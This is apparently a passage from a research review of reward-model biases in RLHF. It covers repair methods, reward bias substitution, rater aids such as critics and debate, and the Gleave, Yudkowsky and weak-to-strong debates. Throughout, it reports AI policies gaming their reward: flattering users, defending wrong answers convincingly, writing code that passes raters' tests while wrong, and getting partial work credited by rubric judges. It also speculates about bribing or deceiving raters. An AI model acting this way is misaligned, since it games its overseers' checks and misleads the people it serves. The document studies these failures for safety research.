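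A related test shows how easily the repair can remove too much. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked which label each reward model liked best. A good reward model should prefer high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The table gives the correlation between the preferred label and whether the model got the question right, for different strengths of removal:

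| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by nearly two thirds for two others. In those two, the preference for stated confidence carried information about correctness, and removing the direction removed that information too. A developer can't know the right strength in advance and has to measure it for each model.

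For answer order, the repair significantly reduced the bias in three of the five models. None of the repairs lowered general accuracy much. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, order and hedging together, the average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. But their statistical test only ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, and 5 points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

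Fein and colleagues could not reduce the reward models' bias toward agreeing with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse. Unlike padding, which is a fault whether the answer is right or wrong, agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. A repair would have to subtract points in exactly those cases, and recognizing them requires knowing the correct answer, which is what the reward model is supposed to judge.

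They also put the preference for particular models' writing styles in the resistant group, arguing that it is hard to separate from content and has several sources that vary with the prompt. That is plausible, but the evidence is thinner. The main paper reports correlations between style and score but does not report trying to remove a style direction.

### When a repair moves the bias

Each of these repairs targets one named feature. Reinforcement learning will still push the policy toward whatever else the reward model overrates, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy may then exploit a different bias more than before. They call this reward bias substitution.

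Their main experiment used the Skywork Llama reward model and the small policy Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same set-up in which the unpenalized runs changed so little. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each setting from different random seeds. At λ = 8, cutting 50 tokens from an answer gains 4 points. Without the penalty, a 4-point gap between two answers means the reward model predicts that 98% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring one.

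They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the policy has to answer in its own words while stating its confidence:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
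| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer has higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But at λ = 8 the policy got far more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this. Without the penalty, neither accuracy nor confidence changed, so ordinary training on this reward model wasn't the cause. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

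Lamparth and colleagues think the optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence. Hedges add length, so a policy under pressure to be brief will tend to drop them. The reward model already gave higher scores to answers without hedges, so both parts of the reward would favor dropping them.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from a drop in accuracy rather than a rise in confidence. It isn't obvious that pressure to sound confident would make a policy less accurate. Perhaps learning to be terse left the policy less room to work out its answers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test directly whether the policy was relying more on the reward for confidence. Training with the length penalty alone and no reward model would be a useful further control. If accuracy fell and confidence rose just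 as much, the reward model's preference for confident answers would not be needed to explain the result.

A result from one small model can show that this outcome is possible under fairly standard training, but not how often it happens. The experiment used one policy, one reward model, one set of prompts and short runs. The shifts were clearly significant only at the stronger penalty, and even there the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

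It also doesn't show what the policy will exploit next. Miao and colleagues used the same kind of length penalty on three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessive refusal. They didn't compare the amount of refusal with an unpenalized run, so the penalty may not have caused it. Still, a developer who had read about the trivia experiment and checked only confidence would have missed the excessive refusal.

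### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a repair by running the reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can show whether a repair has removed a bias, moved it, or made the policy worse, even if the true worth of every response is known.

The reason is that the same repair has different effects on different reference models. In the simple case they use for the proof, the features of the reference model's responses are normally distributed and the score adds them up with equal weight. When a developer removes the reward for length, the average of any other feature in the trained policy's outputs changes by

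− cov(length, feature) / β

The covariance is positive if the reference model's longer responses have more of the feature and negative if they have less. Suppose β = 1 and each feature has a standard deviation of 1. If one reference model's shorter responses tend to sound more confident, with a covariance of −0.5, the repair raises confidence by half a standard deviation. If length and confidence are uncorrelated in another reference model's responses, confidence doesn't change. The same formula applies to true worth, so the repair can help one policy and harm the other. The same test set gives the same results in both cases.

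The proof uses four such reference models and keeps the reward model, the repair and the test set the same. One policy improves with no side effects, another improves but also shifts on a second bias, a third gets worse and shifts on the second bias, and the last gets worse without that shift.

Substitution, as formally defined, doesn't always mean that one bias has replaced another. The definition covers any change in another bias, including a decrease, as long as true worth doesn't improve. In the proof's example of substitution, the second bias shrinks. Reversing the sign of one covariance gives an example in which one bias does replace another, so the theorem still holds.

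Test sets are still useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models of varying quality, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance and 0.61 with reinforcement learning performance. A good test score is decent evidence that a reward model is good in general, but it can't prove that a particular repair worked.

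Comparing the policies' outputs with and without the repair can certify it, provided the comparison covers true worth and every other bias of interest. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, though it follows almost directly from their definitions, because they define the outcomes by those same measurements. The certificate covers only the features that were measured.

By this standard, published repairs have not shown much. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests, and one of the two is Fein and colleagues' direction removal, which Lamparth helped to develop. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't adequately track other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the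 repair's effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of these repairs may well have worked, but the studies didn't collect the evidence that would show it.

The recommendations follow from this:

- Use the repaired reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, and compare the results with the unrepaired one.
- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs, as well as correctness, whichever bias the repair was for.
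- Repeat the test with at least two reference models from different families.
- Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after, because a repair that halves the spread has the same effect as doubling β.
- If quality falls, try a fraction of the correction. If some fraction helps, the repair was too strong. If none does, it was probably removing something useful.

Best-of-n makes the first of these easy because it needs no training. But it applies much less selection pressure than reinforcement learning usually does, so it could miss a shift that appears only under stronger pressure.

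### When the raters share the bias

A developer who is sure that the raters are wrong can still overrule them with a penalty. If raters like lists and the developer has evidence that lists don't help readers, the developer can subtract points for lists, which works as well as it does for any other feature. A penalty fails when the raters' mistake isn't tied to a feature that can be penalized. The policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to defend wrong answers convincingly, but good answers also come with convincing evidence, so the only way to separate the two is to find out which answers are wrong.

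The simplest aid is more time, but its benefit is limited, since the raters in work that Casper and colleagues cite missed many critical errors even with no time limit. Tools can help more, because they let raters check an answer instead of relying on their impression of it. For example, a rater can look up the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc instead of trusting four fluent paragraphs. The lines drawn in the robot hand's scene helped in the same way.

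However, training a policy on raters' verdicts also rewards it for getting wrong answers past the tools they use. Wen and colleagues' raters could write their own tests for the programs they judged. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the policies learned to write less readable code that passed such tests even when it was wrong, though they had never seen the tests during training. A short test written in a hurry checks the obvious cases, so a program can pass by getting only those right.

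Another approach is to have an AI system write a critique of each answer for the rater to read. Checking a specific objection may be easier than finding the flaw unaided. Suppose a rater working alone notices 40% of serious errors, a critic also finds 40%, and the rater accepts 90% of the critic's valid objections. If the errors the critic finds are independent of those the rater notices, the rater now catches about 62%. If the critic finds only errors the rater would have noticed anyway, the rater still catches 40%. Critics can also mislead the rater. If this one raises a false objection to one correct answer in five, and the rater believes half of those objections, the rater will reject 10% of the correct answers because of it.

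In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the rater decides between them. This addresses a weakness in the ordinary set-up, where the policy argues for its own answer unopposed. An opponent of the padded Mont Blanc answer could quote its explanation of air pressure and ask why pressure matters if the boiling point never changes. The rater could see the problem without knowing any physics.

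Debate relies on false claims being easier to attack than to defend. When the answer to a question depends on a long calculation or an obscure source, the rater may be unable to tell a real refutation from a confident bluff. Training the debaters to win would then make them better at bluffing, the same effect that Wen and colleagues found with a single policy.

To test whether any of these aids works, researchers need questions with known answers. They would first have the same kind of raters judge a set of answers with and without the aid. They would then train a policy on the aided raters' verdicts and repeat the test on its outputs. An aid could pass the first test and fail the second, for the same reason that a repaired reward model can do well on a fixed test set and still reward a policy for bad outputs.

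The rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues shows how far a judge can slip between those two points. A weak AI judge applied the rubric during training, and a panel of stronger AI judges reviewed its decisions. As Lamparth and colleagues report, the panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. The policy had learned to meet half of a two-part criterion, to hint at content that the rubric wanted stated, and to mention roughly the right topic. A rubric is meant to make judging more careful, and this one was leading the weak judge to give more undeserved credit as training went on. (The panel's decisions are not an answer key, but a stronger judge is at least a partly independent check.)

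AI helpers may also share the raters' biases, or have worse ones. The three AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattering answers far more than people did. If raters followed the recommendations of a helper with that preference even occasionally, their labels would favour flattering answers more than if they had worked alone. Two debaters built from the same language model may both treat the same false claim as true, or both fail to flag an answer that tells users what they want to hear. The rater then hears no objection and may conclude that the answer is sound.

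Developers can check for this before raters see the helper's work, using the same paired tests they use on reward models. They could give a critic neutral and flattering versions of the same wrong answer and count how often it finds the error in each. A critic that finds the error less often in the flattering version would give raters less help in the cases where they need it most.

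## What each failure predicts for more capable systems

A larger reward model usually makes fewer mistakes, but a more capable policy can find more of those that remain and can write answers that raters cannot check. Researchers disagree about whether fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors on adversarial inputs as fast as the policy exploits them. They also disagree about whether a better learner copies its raters' systematic biases or corrects for them.

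### Will reward models stay exploitable?

Adam Gleave argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that they probably will. He considers plans in which a helper AI system, such as a reward model, guides the training of a main system. He rates reinforcement learning against a reward model as one of the riskiest, because training rewards the main system for anything that raises the helper's score. Imitating human demonstrations is safer in his view, since an imitator gains little by fooling the helper, but it limits the main system to around human level.

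Most of his evidence comes from outside language. The standard example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by Nicholas Carlini, is an imperceptibly altered photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Researchers have written a huge number of papers on defenses against such changes, with modest results. Gleave reports that a leading defense from 2022 guaranteed the right label for 77.8% of test photographs against a tiny change, and for 54.6% against a change three times as large but still invisible. The best undefended classifier labeled 91.0% of unaltered photographs correctly.

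Superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness either. Gleave and his colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. The same exploit worked on two other Go programs, so it looks like a weakness that similar training produces each time rather than a quirk of one network. An ensemble of Go programs might have shared that weakness.

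Gleave subjectively estimates a 20% chance that researchers solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. His standard for "solved" is lenient, requiring only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. He also sees some reason for hope, since these systems may be exploitable because they are still incompetent in places, and better ones may not be. KataGo, for example, was known to misjudge positions that require careful counting.

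Results on reward models give some support to both views. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger reward models suffered less from overoptimization. Tiwari and colleagues' token search raised the score by 0.72 on a 1.5B reward model but by only 0.07 on a 7B model in the same series. But the gibberish found in 2026 scored higher than GPT-5's answers on an 8B reward model that led its benchmark, and the 2025 attack in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* succeeded 79% of the time against a 340B model. That attack succeeded more often against two smaller models, but the three models differed in more than size.

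A larger reward model therefore seems to resist some attacks but not all. None of these attacks grew stronger as the reward model grew, but they would if developers scaled up the policy too. A more informative experiment would train reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons, give each attacker a fixed fraction of the computing power used for its target, and measure whether attacks succeed less often against larger models.

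### Can fresh labels keep up?

An exploitable reward model doesn't necessarily produce a bad policy, because raters can reject nonsensical outputs and developers can refit the model. Gleave worries that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. A critic replied in the comments on his essay that the reward model only has to be accurate on outputs the current policy produces, not withstand every possible attack. The critic argued that each round of labels extends this accuracy to outputs slightly further from the current ones, and the policy can safely move that far before the next round.

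On this view, weak robustness just means that developers need labels more often. Suppose the policy finds a new exploit about 100 steps after each refit. If developers refit every 500 steps, the policy trains on a bad signal 80% of the time. If they refit every 100 steps, it almost never does, but they need five times as many rounds of labels. Tiwari and colleagues' policy reached a perfect score with zero accuracy in fewer than 100 steps, so the assumed figure is plausible.

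Gleave accepted this framing of the ordinary case but thought it could require too many labels to be practical. The number needed depends on how far each correction generalizes. Suppose a reward model has 30 independent quirks and every combination of them makes a different exploit. If labels on one exploit train the reward model to ignore the quirk behind it, 30 corrections are enough. If they fix only that exact combination, the model may need 2³⁰, or about a billion. The critic replied that RLHF already works with practical amounts of data and that larger models have tended to need less, and he saw no reason for that trend to reverse.

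Gleave suggested that RLHF may need little training today because it mostly brings out skills that the language model already learned by imitating human text. Teaching a skill that no human has could take far more training. Developers could not afford human labels for all of it, so they would rely more on the reward model. The critic doubted this, arguing that to predict text by many different people, a model may have to become more capable than any of them. RLHF might then only need to bring out superhuman skills, not teach them.

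In the repeated relabeling experiment described earlier, the gains leveled off after a few rounds. But the experiment used a simulated rater and tasks that language models could already do, so it didn't test the case that worries Gleave.

Gleave and the critic disagreed less about how much harm would result. The critic expected this failure to make systems less useful rather than dangerous. It also doesn't require a clever policy, so it should appear early, while developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave agreed that the worst outcome in the ordinary loop is probably a useless policy that keeps moving from one exploit to the next. But he suggested that rewarding bad behavior even briefly might instill a tendency that later training would only teach the policy to hide. The critic saw no reason to expect that, and Gleave said his case didn't depend on it. If it mattered, developers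 could return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after every refit, so that the final policy never benefits from an exploit.

The critic's reassurance holds only if raters can recognize the bad output and mistakes do little harm before they are corrected. When an answer is too complex for people to judge and AI helpers judge it instead, nobody may be able to correct the error. During training, a policy that writes gibberish for an afternoon wastes some computing time. But if a developer uses the reward model to block dangerous outputs from a released system, a filter that misses one in a million will pass about 1,000 in a billion attempts, and new labels will arrive only after the damage. The critic himself acknowledged that a reward model that never gave a very bad output a decent score would be valuable for this purpose.

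### Errors that a better learner learns better

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the pessimistic case about systematic biases in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will also learn their errors. He concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing their ratings would kill the raters, because the highest-rated outcomes would be ones that exploit their mistakes.

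Label errors do more harm to a more capable learner only when the errors are regular. Suppose raters label statements as true or false and get 20% wrong. If each label has the same independent chance of being wrong, the correct label is still the more likely one for every statement, and a learner that always gives the more likely label can be right every time. Now suppose all the wrong labels fall on statements about one popular misconception. A learner that can recognize those statements will repeat the misconception and be right 80% of the time. A cruder learner that can't distinguish them might treat the wrong labels as noise and do better. More labels from the same raters make the first learner less accurate, because they help it find the misconception.

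Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't likewise reduce performance slightly instead of causing a catastrophe.

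The arithmetic makes this result less surprising. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the one correct label brings the correct digit to three. In the experiments behind the claim, researchers also concentrated the noise on particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed near 90% while the correct digit had slightly more labels than any other, then dropped to about 50% when a wrong digit had the same number. One commenter on the dialogue saw the result as support for Yudkowsky, whose argument concerns cases where raters usually choose the wrong answer. Another saw it as evidence against him, since labels that were often wrong in a describable way had done little damage. Both readings are consistent with the data, because the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a wrong label is the most common.

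Digit recognition also tolerates label errors better than reward modeling does. A classifier only has to put the right label first, so an error that leaves it first does no harm. A reward model has to get the size of each preference right, because a policy trades features off against one another. Rater errors can therefore change what a policy learns even when most raters are right. Suppose well-informed raters would choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 20% of the time, and the actual raters choose it 40% of the time. The majority is right in both cases, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty for flattery shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.41. A flattering answer with another advantage worth 0.5 points will now win, though it should have lost by 0.89.

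### Predicting the rater or judging the answer

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the learner forms an accurate picture of its raters. Paul Christiano's essay "Two Kinds of Generalization" (2015) explains why it might not. He describes two systems for labeling videos. One predicts which label a person would give. The other models how descriptions correspond to videos, in roughly the way a person's brain does, and picks the label that fits. They agree on ordinary videos. But if a video consists of text offering the viewer $100 to label it an apple, the first system may predict that a person would take the money and so label it an apple, while the second would label it as text.

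The two kinds of reward model would also score the padded answer about Mont Blanc differently. The first would predict which answer a rater who hasn't checked the physics would choose, and so score the padded one higher. The second would use what it has learned about air pressure and score the correct one higher. If the raters were right about most of the training comparisons, both models would fit the data almost equally well.

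Which kind training produces depends on which is easier to learn. Christiano suggests that a search for the shortest program would tend to find the first kind and a search for the smallest circuit the second. A short program can run for a very long time, so simulating a person in detail adds little to its length. A circuit has to include every step of the computation, so simulating a person on top of understanding the video makes it much larger. Neural networks resemble circuits in this respect, which is mildly encouraging. But a reward model doesn't have to simulate a whole person to predict their mistakes. Representing raters' preference for confident answers takes very little circuitry, and the paired tests show that reward models learn such regularities easily.

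In the comments on Davis's dialogue, where different people wrote the two characters' lines, Doomimir argued that pretraining should make raters' weaknesses easier to learn, because the internet contains plenty of material about how people can be fooled. Simplicia agreed that the knowledge was there. When asked how to get good ratings, GPT-4 included bribing the rater in its list of suggestions. But being able to describe bribery when asked doesn't mean a model is trying to maximize its ratings.

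Fein and colleagues' tests give a little evidence that scale reduces some biases in reward models. Of the two Skywork models built on Qwen, the larger favored a mistaken user's answer little more than half as often as the smaller. It also lost less accuracy when the correct answer hedged, but slightly more when the correct answer was padded. These results don't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which is about questions that raters reliably get wrong. The tests instead used questions with known answers, which the models could often work out. Where raters are reliably wrong, a larger model would count as biased for doing what it was trained to do.

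### Odd text, flattery and mistakes nobody notices

In the dialogue, Doomimir and Simplicia also disagree about which failure to fear. Doomimir expects the functions that networks learn to have "weird squiggles", regions where something looks ordinary to the network but not to people, and he expects a powerful optimizer to find them. Simplicia thinks such errors will fade. In the comments, she cited the "pls halp" summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, whose reward model had only 1.3 billion parameters. She suspected that a larger one would not have made that mistake, just as image generators stopped producing certain distortions when they became larger.

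She expected flattery to persist but found it much less frightening than a model that threatens or bribes its raters. Her reasoning rested partly on the KL penalty. If the reference model flatters the user in one answer out of ten, flattering every time incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. If it offers a bribe in one answer out of a million, always offering one incurs a penalty of about 13.8β. That is still far smaller than the penalty for the gibberish found in deliberate searches, so bribery is an intermediate case. A later commenter noted that threats and promises are common in ordinary web text, so a model can stay close to that text and still be unsafe.

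Doomimir argued instead that bribes are absent because they don't work, since raters know that a chatbot can't pay them. Deceiving a rater is easier than bribing one, so a policy selected for high ratings should learn to deceive. This fits the training runs, in which policies that raters judged under time pressure became better at defending wrong answers. It doesn't follow that any of these policies intended to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more common, and an answer can mislead people without a plan behind it.

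Simplicia's main ground for optimism was that developers can study today's systems and correct their mistakes before later ones become dangerous. Doomimir replied that this works only for mistakes that somebody notices. His examples included:

- A falsehood that most raters believe. The policy might have learned the truth from specialist papers, but the ratings teach it to state the falsehood.
- Detailed citations that nobody has time to check. Answers that contain them look well supported, so the policy learns to invent them.
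- Advice that works in the short term and has terrible costs decades later, as leaded gasoline did. Raters score an answer within minutes of reading it.

He added that the summarization experiment could not have revealed mistakes of this kind, because it used human ratings as its final standard. Simplicia had cited that experiment as evidence that the KL penalty works.

Another commenter extended the argument to superhuman skills. Suppose people rate a system's code partly by how many security holes they find in it. Once the system can write holes that no person would find, the ratings no longer favor secure code over code with well-hidden holes. But the raters don't reward hidden holes either, so holes should become common only if they come with something raters like, such as shorter code or faster delivery. That will sometimes be the case, since security often takes extra work, but the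 commenter's prediction that training would produce code full of hidden holes is too strong.

Simplicia can fairly point out that raters were right often enough to produce assistants that mostly do what people ask, and that good behavior learned on questions people can check seems to carry over to some they can't. Doomimir gave no estimate of how quickly this should break down. But his argument also explains why an absence of visible trouble is weak evidence.

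### A weak supervisor and a strong student

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this dispute without waiting for superhuman systems. They used a small language model as the rater, or supervisor, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. Because the researchers had the correct answers, they could check whether the student had copied the supervisor's mistakes.

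*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a later discussion of the work, quotes the reasoning behind it. A model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the things the student model already knows are wanted, and imperfect labels might be enough for that.

EleutherAI, a research group that has run its own experiments of this kind, explains how Burns and colleagues measured success. They compared the student with the supervisor and with a "ceiling", a copy of the large model fine-tuned on correct labels:

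performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap, for a score of 0.5. It would score 0 if it imitated its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Both sides in the comments on Davis's dialogue claimed this result. One commenter estimated from the paper's graphs that the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. When it was right, the student agreed with it about 90% of the time. When it was wrong, the student still agreed about 70% of the time, though this varied a lot with the student's size. The student's errors then add up as follows:

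| | Share of questions | Student wrong | Contribution to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Supervisor wrong | 40% | 70% | 28 points |
| Total | 100% | | 34 points |

On these figures, the student was right 66% of the time, only slightly more often than its supervisor. The commenter attributed all 28 points to copying and concluded that copied errors were already the main obstacle.

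Another commenter objected that this assumes the student would otherwise have got all of those questions right. Some questions are hard, and a large model may get them wrong for the same reasons as a small one. If a student trained on correct labels would still have missed 30% of the questions that the supervisor missed, that would account for 12 of the 28 points and leave about 16 for copying. The graphs he was discussing didn't show how the student would have done with correct labels, so the real figure couldn't be worked out from them.

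The objectors also pointed out that larger students, trained on labels from the same supervisor, agreed with its mistakes less often. If a better learner always learned its supervisor's errors better, agreement with those errors should have risen with size.

But in the same paper, the large student heavily copied the supervisor's errors when the researchers made them easy to predict. This is almost exactly Yudkowsky's condition, and one skeptic of the 28-point estimate considered the result the best reason to doubt the optimistic reading. A small language model's mistakes on hard questions are fairly irregular, so they are harder to learn than the right answers. Human raters' preference for confident, well-formatted answers is very regular, so the main results may understate how much a reward model will copy people's errors.

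The results on reward modeling fit this concern. Burns and colleagues also trained students to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to RLHF, and the students recovered much less of the gap than on language tasks. They warned that ordinary RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Special training methods helped on some tasks, including one that encouraged the student to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. That method could make a reward model worse, because the model's confident preferences may be biases.

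In one set of later experiments, a student fine-tuned directly on weak labels learned to reproduce their mistakes, so it did no better than the labels allowed. A method that had the strong model refine the labels first did better. A limit has also been proved for random feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If the supervisor is trained as well as possible, the student's error can't be lower than roughly the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could therefore produce a student with an error near 0.01, but getting the student's error close to zero still requires a supervisor that makes almost no errors. It is unknown whether anything like this limit holds for large language models.

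In those simple networks, the student beats its supervisor because training stops early, after the student has learned the broad pattern in the labels but before it learns the supervisor's peculiar mistakes. One commenter on the dialogue expected early stopping to work for larger models too, so that performance would level off with scale but rarely get worse. But developers need some trustworthy labels to know when to stop. A bias toward length or confidence is also one of the simplest patterns in the data, so a network learns it early, and stopping early might preserve the bias and lose some of the substance.

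All of these experiments also measure a student's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which is not a direct measure of reward hacking, because a policy doesn't sample a reward model's errors at their average rate. Suppose a larger reward model gets 10% of comparisons wrong instead of 20%. If the remaining errors all favor confident wrong answers, a policy trained against it may still learn to write confident wrong answers. To test this, researchers would have to train policies against reward models fitted to weak labels, then check the policies' outputs against the correct answers. If policies trained against larger reward models exploited the supervisor's mistakes less, that would be much stronger evidence for the optimists than the accuracy figures.

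### How the harm could grow

Doomimir's last argument was about using one generation of AI systems to train the next. A bias that is harmless in a chatbot becomes more serious when the chatbot labels comparisons or criticizes answers for its successor, because the successor learns the bias from a source that developers trust. The studies of released models suggest that sycophancy can already pass from one model to another through example answers. Simplicia concluded instead that systems that turn out mostly well can help people avoid mistakes in training later ones.

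Whether she is right depends on which mistakes the helpers share. An AI critic with knowledge of physics can flag the padded Mont Blanc answer as wrong for raters, and better critics will have more of that knowledge. But a critic trained on ratings that favored agreement may not flag an error it can detect, so greater knowledge helps only if training also rewards the system for using it. Tang and colleagues found something like this when models gave in to a user even though their reasoning still contained the correct position.

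Yudkowsky's conclusion goes much further than this evidence. It is about a system that maximizes ratings perfectly, and current training stops far short of that. Training can also reinforce a policy only for things it has tried, which rules out many of the extreme strategies a perfect maximizer would find. More capable policies will try a wider range of things, so they should come closer to his limiting case, but no experiment has yet shown how fast.

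The table shows what each failure predicts. It separates biases that raters share from biases that only the reward model has, because scale and labels affect the two differently.

| | Adversarial inputs | Biases that raters don't share | Biases that raters share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a larger reward model | Harder to find, but probably still present | Should shrink as the model predicts raters better | Little improvement, and possibly more faithful copying |
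| Effect of a more capable policy | Finds more of them if the penalty is weak | Exploits them more smoothly | Finds errors that raters can't detect |
| Visibility | High to anyone who reads the output | Moderate, and paired tests can find them | Low without an outside standard |
| Effect of more labels from the same raters | Large, if raters see the strange outputs | Helpful, especially with matched pairs | None, or worse |
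| Likely harm | Wasted training, or a filter that fails at a bad moment | Worse answers that users may complain about | Persuasive errors that users welcome and later models inherit |
| Result that would count against the prediction | Attacks of proportionate strength stop working on larger reward models | The bias persists in larger models despite ample balanced data | Policies exploit weak supervisors less as reward models grow |
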